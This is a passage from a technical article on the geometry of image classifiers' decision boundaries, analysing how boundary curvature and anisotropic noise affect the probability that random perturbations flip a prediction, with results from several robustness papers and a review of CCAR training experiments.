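The prediction flips when this reaches $R^2$, or equivalently when

$$\|\delta\|^2 + 2(R-\tau)\,u\cdot\delta \;\ge\; 2R\tau - \tau^2 .$$

In high dimensions, noise of length $r$ is nearly orthogonal to $u$, so the second term is usually small. The noise therefore almost certainly leaves the ball once $r^2$ is clearly greater than $2R\tau - \tau^2$. A long enough step at right angles to the radius always ends outside the ball, so the noise doesn't have to point at the boundary.

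At a flat boundary, noise must have length $\tau\sqrt{D}$ to flip the prediction in 16% of draws. For the ball, shorter noise is enough if $2R\tau - \tau^2 < \tau^2 D$, which simplifies to $R < \tau(D+1)/2$. Curvature therefore matters for noise of length $\tau\sqrt{D}$ once $R$ falls below about $\tau D/2$.

Shorter noise needs a more strongly curved boundary to have the same effect. If $R$ is much larger than $\tau$, we can replace $\|\delta\|^2$ by its typical value $\sigma^2$ and divide the flip condition by $2R$, which gives

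$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \;\approx\; Q\!\left(\frac{\tau - \sigma^2/2R}{s}\right).$$

This is the flat-boundary formula with the distance reduced by $\sigma^2/2R$. The table applies it to an ImageNet-size picture with $\tau = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, so $\sigma^2 = 1{,}505$.

| Radius $R$ | Reduced distance $\tau - \sigma^2/2R$ | Flip probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (flat) | 1 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ |
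| 5,000 | 0.85 | $10^{-17}$ |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 753 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | −0.51 | above 99.9999% |

All of these balls are very large, given that two images of this size with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 388 apart. Even the smallest ball's surface is almost flat at the scale of the margin. But the noise vector is 39 times as long as the margin, and over that distance even slight curvature has a significant effect.

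As $D$ grows with $R$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ fixed, $s$ tends to zero. The flip probability then tends to 1 if $\sigma^2 > 2R\tau - \tau^2$ and to 0 if $\sigma^2 < 2R\tau - \tau^2$.

If the rival class occupies the ball and $x$ lies outside it, the boundary bends away from $x$. The correction then changes sign, so the noise has to cover a distance of about $\tau + \sigma^2/2R$. With $R = 500$, the flip probability falls below $10^{-130}$.

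### Why the average curvature decides

Real boundaries bend by different amounts in different directions. Let $u$ now be the unit vector from $x$ to the nearest boundary point, and let $v$ be the part of the noise perpendicular to $u$. To second order, a point displaced sideways by $v$ meets the boundary at a distance of

$$\tau - \tfrac12\, v\cdot Hv$$

along $u$. The symmetric matrix $H$ describes how the boundary bends. Its eigenvalues $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_{D-1}$ are the principal curvatures, each the inverse of a radius and each belonging to one of $D-1$ perpendicular directions along the boundary. We count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends towards $x$. For the surface of a ball that contains $x$, all of them equal $1/R$.

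The components of $v$ along the principal directions are $s z_i$, with independent standard normal $z_i$. The quadratic term is therefore

$$\tfrac12\, v\cdot Hv = \frac{\sigma^2}{2D}\sum_i \kappa_i z_i^2, \qquad \text{mean } \frac{\sigma^2}{2D}\operatorname{tr}H, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\sqrt{\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_i\kappa_i^2}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the sum of the principal curvatures. Writing $\bar\kappa = \operatorname{tr}H/(D-1)$ for their average, the mean is close to $\sigma^2\bar\kappa/2$. If the standard deviation is small compared with $s$, then

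$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \;\approx\; Q\!\left(\frac{\tau - \sigma^2\bar\kappa/2}{s}\right).$$

The effect of curvature therefore depends on its average over all directions, not on its largest value. A single strongly curved direction makes little difference, because the noise moves the point only about $s$ along it. The curvature in that direction also cannot exceed $1/\tau$, because the boundary would then come within a distance $\tau$ of $x$. In the ImageNet-size example, one direction with this maximum curvature reduces the distance by only $0.005\,z^2$.

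Curvature matters when the boundary curves in many directions at once. Suppose the boundary has radius $R$ in $n$ directions and is straight in the others, like the wall of a cylinder. Noise then typically crosses it once $ns^2 > 2R\tau - \tau^2$. In the example, a radius of 8 in 1% of the directions has about the same effect as a radius of 753 in all of them. The rule that flips the prediction when the energy in a class block reaches a fixed level is one such case, with $R = \tau$ and $n$ close to $K$.

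Curvatures of opposite sign cancel. If the boundary bends towards $x$ along half the directions and away from it along the other half, all with a radius of 500, the average curvature is zero and the quadratic term is typically only 0.005. The cancellation becomes unreliable when the radius falls below about $\sigma/\sqrt2 = 27$, because at that radius the fluctuations of the quadratic term are as large as $s$.

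Curvature also changes how the flip probability scales with dimension. With $s$ and $\tau$ fixed, adding directions parallel to a flat boundary doesn't change the flip probability. At a curved boundary, each direction with curvature $\kappa_i$ shifts the distance by $s^2\kappa_i/2$ on average, so at fixed $\bar\kappa$ the total shift grows in proportion to $D$.

### Two concentric spheres

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a data set in which curvature of this kind is unavoidable. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. If a classifier places its boundary halfway between them, at radius 1.15, every point has a margin $\tau$ of 0.15. Curvature starts to matter at a radius of $\tau D/2 = 37.5$, and the boundary's radius is far smaller than that, so the boundary is very strongly curved.

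Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.7$ moves a point from the inner sphere to a typical radius of $\sqrt{1 + 0.49} = 1.22$, beyond the boundary, and flips its prediction in about 99% of draws. The same noise moves a point from the outer sphere to a typical radius of $\sqrt{1.69 + 0.49} = 1.48$, farther from the boundary than before, and practically never flips its prediction. Both spheres are 0.15 from the boundary, and a flat boundary at that distance would give a flip probability of about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for either class.

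A larger margin for the inner class would help only against shorter noise. Even if the boundary coincided with the outer sphere, noise longer than $\sqrt{1.3^2 - 1} = 0.83$ would usually carry inner points across it. This limit comes from the data, because noise that long moves an inner point into the region of the outer class.

### Conditions that guarantee flat-boundary behaviour

Three papers already discussed give conditions under which results for flat boundaries carry over to curved ones. For each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball in each class's region that touches the boundary there, and keep the smaller of the two radii. They define the curvature $\kappa$ as the inverse of the smallest such radius over all boundary points, so it describes the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

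Their Theorem 2 concerns the shortest flipping perturbation $r_m$ in a random subspace of dimension $m$, for two classes whose boundary is at distance $\tau$. If

$$\kappa\tau \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{D},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 4p$,

$$\left(1 - 0.625\,\kappa\tau\zeta_2\frac{D}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_1\frac{D}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{\|r_m\|}{\tau} \;\le\; \left(1 + 2.25\,\kappa\tau\zeta_2\frac{D}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_2\frac{D}{m}} .$$

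The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are those of the $\sqrt{D/m}$ law for linear classifiers.

For the upper bound, the proof replaces the boundary with the surface of a ball that lies inside the rival's region and touches the boundary at the point nearest $x$. Any perturbation that reaches this ball has also reached the rival's region. For the lower bound, the proof uses a ball on the side of $x$. Both cases reduce to a line and a circle in a plane. A ray at angle $\theta$ to the normal reaches the tangent line at distance $\tau/\cos\theta$, and replacing the line with the circle changes this distance by a fraction of at most a constant times $\kappa\tau\tan^2\theta$. For a random subspace, $\tan^2\theta$ is of order $D/m$, which explains the factor $m/D$ in the condition.

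Corollary 1 extends the result to $C$ classes. The curvature condition, with each rival's own distance $\tau_k$ in place of $\tau$, must hold for every rival closer than $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2 D/m}\;\tau$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 4(C+2)p$,

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1\frac{D}{m}}\;\tau \;\le\; \|r_m\| \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2\frac{D}{m}}\;\tau .$$

The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so it allows the sharp corners where the boundaries of different pairs meet.

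The table below shows how strict Theorem 2 is for an ImageNet-size image with $p = 0.05$. The last column gives the radius below which curvature noticeably shortens the perturbation when the class region is a ball. It follows from the earlier comparison, with $\tau\sqrt{D/m}$ as the flat-boundary length.

| $m$ | $\zeta_2$ | Smallest radius that Theorem 2 allows | Radius at which a ball's curvature matters, $\tau D/2m$ |
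| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,087 | $820{,}000{,}000\,\tau$ | $75{,}000\,\tau$ |
| 151 (0.1% of $D$) | 1.39 | $6{,}900\,\tau$ | $500\,\tau$ |
| 1,505 (1% of $D$) | 1.10 | $550\,\tau$ | $50\,\tau$ |

For $m = 1$, the theorem requires a radius about 11,000 times larger than the ball example suggests. With 1,000 classes and a probability of 90%, Corollary 1 requires a radius of more than $10^{15}\,\tau$. Most of this excess comes from $\zeta_2$, which has to cover random lines almost parallel to the boundary. The ball example has the same dependence on $D/m$, so that dependence is not an artefact of the proof.

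Franceschi and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which they call "locally approximately flat". It constrains the boundary only within a ball of radius $\eta$ around $x$. There, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point, at distances $(1-\gamma)\tau$ and $(1+\gamma)\tau$ from $x$. It may have any shape between these planes, including kinks, so the assumption can apply to ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at edges.

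Let $\sigma_\varepsilon$ be the smallest $\sigma$ at which isotropic Gaussian noise flips the prediction with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon < 1/6$ and $\eta$ is large enough, their Theorem 4 gives

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}}\;\tau\sqrt{D} \;\le\; \sigma_\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1+\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\sqrt{4.5\,\varepsilon}}}\;\tau\sqrt{D} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$ and $\gamma = 0$, the bounds are $0.32\,\tau\sqrt{D}$ and $1.16\,\tau\sqrt{D}$, and the exact value for a flat boundary is $0.46\,\tau\sqrt{D}$. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the theorem requires $\eta \approx 1.7\,\tau\sqrt{D}$. Over that distance, a sphere of radius $R$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\eta^2/(2R)$, so it satisfies the condition if $R$ is at least about $3\tau D$, or $460{,}000\,\tau$ for an ImageNet-size picture.

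Sutton and colleagues limit the slope of the boundary instead of its curvature. They describe the boundary as a surface above a plane whose height changes by at most $L$ times the sideways distance. For a point at height $h$ from the surface, measured perpendicular to the plane, noise of length at most $r$ can flip the prediction only if its perpendicular component is at least $h - Lr$. The volume argument for a flat boundary then bounds the probability by

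$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \left(\frac{h}{r} - L\right)^2\right)^{D/2}, \qquad Lr \le h \le r .$$

Their Theorem 14 combines a term of this form with the probability that a random data point lies too close to the surface. For $L > 1$ the exponential term disappears, and the theorem covers only points too far from the surface for the noise to reach it. Even when $L < 1$, the slope has to be small. With $h = 1$ and noise of length 39, $L$ must be less than 0.026, a tilt of 1.5 degrees.

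All three conditions must hold even in the worst direction. A boundary with a few strongly curved directions can violate them even though its average curvature is nearly zero and random noise rarely crosses it. Franceschi and colleagues partly avoid this problem because, as they note, their results still hold if the noisy points satisfy the flatness condition only with high probability.

### Curvature of trained networks' boundaries

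In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted the boundaries of three image classifiers in planes spanned by an adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries were nearly straight except where those of two different classes met. For one network, the curvature of the plotted lines was small enough for Corollary 1 to apply with $m = D/1000$. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that such plots don't measure $\kappa$, the maximum curvature anywhere on the boundary.

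However, the plots show the curvature that is more relevant to random noise. The curvature along a random sideways unit vector $v$ is $v\cdot Hv$, with mean exactly $\bar\kappa$. A boundary with an average radius of $\tau D/2$ would depart from its tangent by a full margin at a sideways distance of $\tau\sqrt{D}$, so a plot that extends that far would show the departure.

Franceschi and colleagues found similarly low curvature along random directions for CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. To test the flat-boundary prediction, they fitted one constant to a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used that constant to predict how much noise VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 ImageNet pictures before its classification flipped in 1.5% of draws. The prediction was accurate for several kinds of noise. If VGG-19's boundaries bent towards the pictures with an average radius of $\tau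 D/20$, the tolerated noise length would be about half the flat-boundary value. An average radius of $\tau D/2$ would reduce it by 15%, which is harder to rule out because the margins came from an attack and may be too large.

Low average curvature is compatible with two results that seem to contradict it, because neither concerns random directions. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network's output along straight lines between pictures and concluded that a hyperplane could not approximate its boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that a model of the boundaries must include curvature to fully explain universal perturbations, which can each flip the predictions for many different pictures.

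In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and the boundaries curved strongly in only a few directions.

The remaining curvatures were not symmetric around zero. The paper's text describes the average curvature near natural pictures as negative, but one of its tables lists it as positive for 97% of pictures with LeNet and 94% with NiN. The sign depends on the order in which the two classes' scores are subtracted. The paper's algorithm for detecting adversarial examples subtracts the predicted class's score from the rival's, so a negative average means that the boundary bends away from the picture. If the table uses the opposite order,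 its positive values also mean that the boundary bends away.

The detection algorithm relies on this asymmetry. A minimal adversarial perturbation moves an image just across the boundary, so a boundary that curves away from the original image curves towards the perturbed one. The algorithm estimates the average curvature from random directions and checks its sign. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet on ImageNet.

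In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define curvature as positive when the boundary bends towards the picture. They measured curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test pictures for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one on adversarial examples. Both networks used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU so that second derivatives exist. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the normally trained network, the average near natural pictures tended to be negative, which agrees with the 2017 result.

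Paiton and colleagues ran an attack repeatedly, each time looking for the shortest perturbation that flipped the prediction and was perpendicular to all earlier ones. The decision boundary was much more curved within the subspace spanned by these perturbations than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, but less in random subspaces, where it was already flatter.

A negative average curvature increases the distance that random noise has to cover, so these networks should flip slightly less often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. Curvature could explain the unexpectedly frequent flips that Sutton and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 only if the boundary bent towards a large share of the pictures. In the 2017 measurements, the average curvature was positive for only 3% of pictures with LeNet and 6% with NiN. Sutton and colleagues used different networks,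 so these measurements don't rule out curvature, but they make inefficient attacks the more likely cause.

The semi-random perturbations from 2016 give a rough upper limit on how strongly a boundary bends away from the input. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, with $m$ equal to 1% of the input dimension, they were about 7% longer than expected for a single flat boundary. If curvature caused all of this excess, the average radius of curvature would be roughly 700 to 800 times the margin. The radius would be larger if an inefficient search caused part of the excess.

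The few strongly curved directions are largely the same for different pictures. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions near 100 training pictures into 200 shared directions, and found that the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading ones near other pictures. The projection of random noise onto this subspace had 0.25 times the length of the full noise vector, as expected for isotropic noise in 3072 dimensions ($\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.25$). For adversarial perturbations, the fraction was 0.64 with LeNet and 0.60 with NiN. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise within this subspace than to noise of the same length perpendicular to it.

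## Noise that reaches the class subspaces unevenly

LeNet's uneven sensitivity shows that the direction of the noise matters as well as its length. The network amplifies some directions and damps others, so noise that is isotropic in the pixels is usually no longer isotropic when it reaches the features. The lemma of Samanta and colleagues assumes isotropic noise in the features, so it does not cover this case.

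### From pixel noise to feature noise

Let $D$ and $s$ refer to the pixels, and let $h(x)$ be the vector of features. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at $x$, with one row for each feature and one column for each pixel value. For small noise,

$$h(x + \delta) \approx h(x) + J\delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[(J\delta)(J\delta)^{\top}] = s^2 J J^{\top}.$$

The feature noise has covariance $s^2JJ^{\top}$, so its variance along a unit vector $v$ in feature space is $s^2\|J^{\top}v\|^2$. This variance is the same in every direction only if $JJ^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity.

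Now let $P$ project onto a class subspace of $K$ feature directions. The projected noise energy has mean

$$s^2\operatorname{tr}(P J J^{\top}) = s^2 \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{block}} \|\nabla h_i(x)\|^2,$$

where the right-hand side applies when the subspace is a block of coordinates. A block therefore receives a lot of noise if its features respond steeply to the pixels, whatever its share of the dimensions.

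To see how much the energy varies, let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ be the noise variances along the principal directions of the subspace, which are the eigenvalues of $s^2PJJ^{\top}P$ within it. The energy is $\sum_i \lambda_i z_i^2$ with independent standard normal $z_i$. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

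The effective number of directions $K_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when one direction receives all the noise, to $K$, when all receive equal amounts. A large $D$ does not make the energy predictable if $K_{\text{eff}}$ is small.

In the running example, a block of 50 features receives a mean energy of 0.1. Suppose one direction receives half of this and the other 49 share the rest equally. Then $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.9, and the relative standard deviation rises from 20% to 71%. The energy exceeds twice its mean in about 8% of draws, compared with 3.5 in 100,000 for isotropic noise.

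For a linear last layer, only the noise along the boundary's unit normal $u$ matters. If $\tau$ is the margin in feature space, then

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \approx Q\!\left(\frac{\tau}{s\,\|J^{\top}u\|}\right).$$

To first order, $\tau/\|J^{\top}u\|$ is the margin in pixel space, because $\|J^{\top}u\|$ is the fastest rate at which changing the pixels can move the features towards the boundary. The expression is therefore the flat-boundary formula for isotropic pixel noise. The pixel-space calculation still holds when the feature noise is uneven, but we cannot assume that every feature direction receives an equal share of the noise.

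The linear approximation can fail for long noise vectors, because $J$ may change considerably along the vector. To second order, the noise also shifts each feature's average, by $s^2/2$ times the sum of that feature's second derivatives with respect to each pixel. This is the same effect that average boundary curvature has.

### When a tenth of the noise energy lies along the normal

Gaussian noise with any covariance can be written as $\sigma$ times a vector with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 1$. Its total energy is again $\sigma^2$, and the share that falls along the boundary's unit normal $u$ is

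$$\omega = u\cdot\Sigma u .$$

The noise component along the normal has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\omega}$, so at a flat boundary the flip probability is exactly $Q(\tau/(\sigma\sqrt{\omega}))$. For isotropic noise, $\omega = 1/D$, which gives the earlier formula.

Theorem 2 of Franceschi and colleagues expresses this as a bound on the tolerated noise. If $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the smallest $\sigma$ at which the noise flips the prediction of a two-class linear classifier with probability $\varepsilon < 1/3$, then

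$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\omega}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\tau} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\sqrt{3\varepsilon}}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\omega}} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$, the outer constants are 0.35 and 1.13, and the exact value is 0.46. The protection factor is $1/\sqrt{\omega}$ instead of $\sqrt{D}$, so when $\omega = 0.1$ it is $1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.2$ regardless of the dimension $D$.

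| $D$ | Protection factor, isotropic | $\sigma$ for 1% flips, isotropic | Protection factor, $\omega = 0.1$ | $\sigma$ for 1% flips, $\omega = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 22 | $9.6\,\tau$ | 3.2 | $1.4\,\tau$ |
| 3,072 | 55 | $24\,\tau$ | 3.2 | $1.4\,\tau$ |
| 150,528 | 388 | $167\,\tau$ | 3.2 | $1.4\,\tau$ |

The same calculation works in feature space. With $\tau = 0.632$ and total feature noise energy 1, isotropic noise flips the prediction to a given rival class with probability $10^{-45}$. If a tenth of the energy lies along the normal to the boundary with that class, the probability is $Q(2)$, or 2.3%.

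Noise can be far from isotropic and still put very little energy along the normal. If $u$ points in a random direction independent of $\Sigma$, the mean of $\omega$ is exactly $1/D$ for every $\Sigma$ with trace 1. Its relative standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$, so $\omega$ is usually close to $1/D$ when the effective number of noise directions, $1/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$, is large. Anisotropic noise is mainly a danger when it aligns with the directions the classifier uses.

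Franceschi and colleagues tested this with noise confined to each picture's nearly white pixels, with the same total energy for every picture. For a randomly oriented normal, they predicted that the noise length for a 15% flip rate would lie between $\tfrac12\sqrt{D}$ and $2\sqrt{D}$ times the margin. The prediction held approximately for VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet pictures, but some pictures with many white pixels tolerated more noise than the upper limit, so the correlation between noise and boundary seems to have protected the classifier here. They suspect the correlation arises because white pixels often belong to the background, so noise on them is not randomly oriented relative to the boundary.

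When noise has few effective directions, its length varies more between draws, which also makes the flatness condition for curved boundaries harder to meet. In Theorem 4 of Franceschi and colleagues, the radius within which the boundary must be nearly flat includes the factor $1 + 8\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)\ln(4/\varepsilon)$. This factor is practically 1 for isotropic noise in a high-dimensional space, but about 46 for noise along a single direction with $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$.

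### Fog, blur and rounding errors

Fog and blur change a picture in a much more structured way than pixel noise does. A crude model of fog adds the same amount $c$ to every pixel value, so the perturbation has length $c\sqrt{D}$ and always lies along one line. Suppose a tenth of the squared length of $u$ falls on that line. For an ImageNet-size picture at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a shift of $c = 1/(388 \times 0.316) = 0.008$ with the right sign then reaches the boundary, while isotropic noise needs a scale of $s = 1$ per pixel value to flip the prediction in 16% of draws. But if $u$ is perpendicular to the line, no shift of this kind has any effect, so the dimension alone doesn't determine whether fog flips the prediction.

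Blur removes fine detail, so the perturbation depends on the detail in the picture. Blurring the same picture twice in the same way gives the same perturbation, so concentration of measure doesn't apply, because nothing is drawn at random. The theory can only compare the length of the perturbation's component along the normal with the margin. Neither Franceschi and colleagues nor Samanta and colleagues report tests with blur or fog.

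Random noise that is smooth over small areas is an intermediate case. If the noise is constant within each $b \times b$ block of pixels and independent between blocks, it spans $D/b^2$ dimensions across all colour channels. A normal that is constant within blocks receives $b^2$ times its isotropic share, which divides the protection factor by $b$. A normal whose weights sum to zero within each block receives no noise.

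Rounding errors behave more like independent noise. If rounding changes each pixel value by at most $r$, a common model treats the errors as independent and uniformly distributed between $-r$ and $r$. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the resulting change in the score has standard deviation $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt3$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. An attacker with the same limit per pixel value can change the score by $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a random $w$, the attacker's change is about $1.4\sqrt{D}$ times the standard deviation. If $w$ uses only one pixel value, the ratio is $\sqrt3$ whatever the value of $D$.

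Theorem 1 of Franceschi and colleagues covers this case and others. Let $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with the largest absolute coordinate for $p = \infty$. The experimenter draws noise uniformly from the set $\|v\|_p \le r$ and chooses $r$ so that a given fraction of draws flips the prediction. For small fractions, $r$ divided by the shortest flipping perturbation in the same norm is, up to constants that do not depend on $D$,

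$$D^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1{p'} = 1 .$$

For $p = 2$ the ratio is $\sqrt{D}$. For a random $w$ it is close to $0.80\sqrt{D}$ when $p = \infty$ and $\sqrt{2D\ln D}$ when $p = 1$, the case that models sparse noise. The ratio is larger for $p = 1$ because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight.

Franceschi and colleagues used the $p = \infty$ case to predict how coarsely one can round a picture's colours before VGG-19's label changes. The prediction was a good approximation for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which kept their label with only 3 bits. They also dithered the pictures, which breaks up the visible bands that plain rounding causes and probably made the errors more like independent noise.

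### Training features into class blocks

To confine each class to its own block, CCAR adds the following penalty to the cross-entropy loss for a picture of class $y$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{D-K}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{block of } y} h_j^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 3 in the experiments. With 512 features and 100 classes, 12 coordinates belong to no block, and the penalty discourages activity there for every class. A class may use any pattern of activity within its own block.

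On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the penalty raised the share of features that were inactive for a typical picture to about 58%, from 11% under cross-entropy alone. It also raised the ratio of the scatter between classes to the scatter within them from 0.77 to 2.44.

In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its features. They compared CCAR with cross-entropy alone and with three other terms added to cross-entropy. Center loss pulls features towards their class's centre, and contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same picture. Non-negative contrastive loss is a variant that favours sparse features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

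| Dataset | Label noise | Cross-entropy | Center loss | Contrastive | Non-negative contrastive | CCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 74.46 | 75.39 | 75.65 | 74.21 | 75.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 70.11 | 73.58 | 74.84 | 72.62 | 75.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 52.74 | 69.70 | 72.34 | 67.27 | 74.21 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 77.64 | 78.34 | 79.84 | 79.14 | 80.62 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 75.68 | 77.16 | 79.56 | 78.56 | 80.42 |
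| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 69.08 | 74.08 | 79.50 | 78.26 | 79.98 |

CCAR performs much better than cross-entropy at 90% label noise, but contrastive loss provides most of the same benefit. At that noise level on ImageNet-100, CCAR and contrastive loss differ by 0.48 points, less than CCAR's standard deviation of 0.64.

On perturbed images, Samanta and colleagues compared CCAR only with cross-entropy, using ImageNet-100 networks trained with 40% label noise. They added Gaussian noise with $s = 0.05$, $0.1$ and $0.2$ after normalising (rescaling) the pixel values. They also ran two attacks that changed each value by at most 8/255: the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD). In their plotted curves, CCAR was more accurate than cross-entropy under Gaussian noise and FGSM, but about equally accurate under PGD.

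CCAR's advantage under Gaussian noise may not come from greater tolerance of that noise, because CCAR probably started about four points ahead. In the main experiments at 40% label noise, it reached 80.52% accuracy on unperturbed pictures and cross-entropy reached 76.20%. The tie under PGD is also hard to interpret, because changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 12, which may have left both networks with almost no accuracy. Comparing the shortest successful attack for each picture would show whether CCAR enlarges the margin.

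None of these experiments tests the noise lemma. Label noise does not perturb the input or the features at test time, and the Gaussian noise was added to the pixels, so it may not have been isotropic in the features. The number of features also stayed at 512, although the lemma describes what happens as it grows. Adding isotropic noise directly to the features would only confirm a chi-square distribution that is already proved. A more informative test would add noise to the pixels, measure the noise energy that reaches each block, and check whether that energy predicts the flips.

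Such a test might reveal a benefit that the lemma omits. Each feature of a ResNet-18 is an average of ReLU outputs. If those outputs all stay at zero under small noise, the feature's row in $J$ is zero and no noise reaches the feature. An inactive rival block could therefore receive less noise than the lemma assumes. But noise would still reach the true class's block, and the benefit would matter only if it increased the margin in pixel space.

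### How many dimensions a class occupies

Small class blocks are plausible if the pictures of a class vary in only a few ways. For each class, Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of two sets: natural pictures of the class, and all inputs that a network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. They call the second set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from pictures of uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until it passed 0.9.

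They used two estimators. The participation ratio applies the formula for $K_{\text{eff}}$ to the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only lower bounds for the network regions.

| Set of inputs | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
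| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural CIFAR-10 pictures | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural pictures of scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Region of CLIP for a text description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The main comparison, of about 20 dimensions with 3,060, mixes different estimators. Comparisons that use the same estimator are 10 with 3,060 and 20 with at least 500, which are still very large differences. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more inputs as members of a class than people do, and that this explains adversarial examples.

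A ball with a radius of one thousandth has all 3,072 dimensions and almost no volume, but the conclusion depends on treating dimension as a measure of volume. In the strict sense, the network's region always has full dimension if it is not empty, because the class probability is continuous and an input above 0.9 stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The human concept of a cat also has full dimension, since people still recognise a cat under faint noise. Natural photographs are only a small part of what people would accept as a picture of a cat, so their dimension is not the dimension of the human concept.

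The participation ratio also depends on how evenly the samples vary across directions. A set of pictures with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in each of the other 3,062 varies in every direction, but its participation ratio is only 17. The starting pictures were uniform noise, which already has a participation ratio of 3,072 in the limit of many samples. For the networks with the highest-dimensional regions, the squared distance from the starting picture to the sample fell towards zero, while two random pictures have an average squared distance of 512. Those samples were almost copies of their starting points, so much of their high dimension came from the sampling method.

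Salvatore and colleagues' own toy model shows that size matters too. They replace the region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid and find that its expected squared distance from a random picture is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of its principal radii. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with $D = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$, the result is 468, not much less than the 512 for a single point. The ellipsoid comes close to a typical picture only if it is also large.

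The probability that random noise flips a prediction is the probability that it lands in a rival class's region, which depends on where that region lies relative to the picture. The half-space beyond a flat boundary has full dimension and infinite volume, yet with $D = 3{,}072$, isotropic noise ten times as long as the margin enters it only about once in 67 million draws. Flips can therefore be rare even if every picture has a high-dimensional rival region nearby. Salvatore and colleagues' gradient search shows that a chosen perturbation can reach such a region, but not that random noise would often do so.

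### Compressed and averaged features

Two theories of why margins are small start from the features a network learns to use, meaning directions in the input that help to separate the classes. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest training point. Its first example has $D$ training points in $D$ dimensions, each with its own label and independent standard normal coordinates. The points are at least about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, so the nearest-point classifier tolerates any perturbation shorter than about $0.7\sqrt{D}$.

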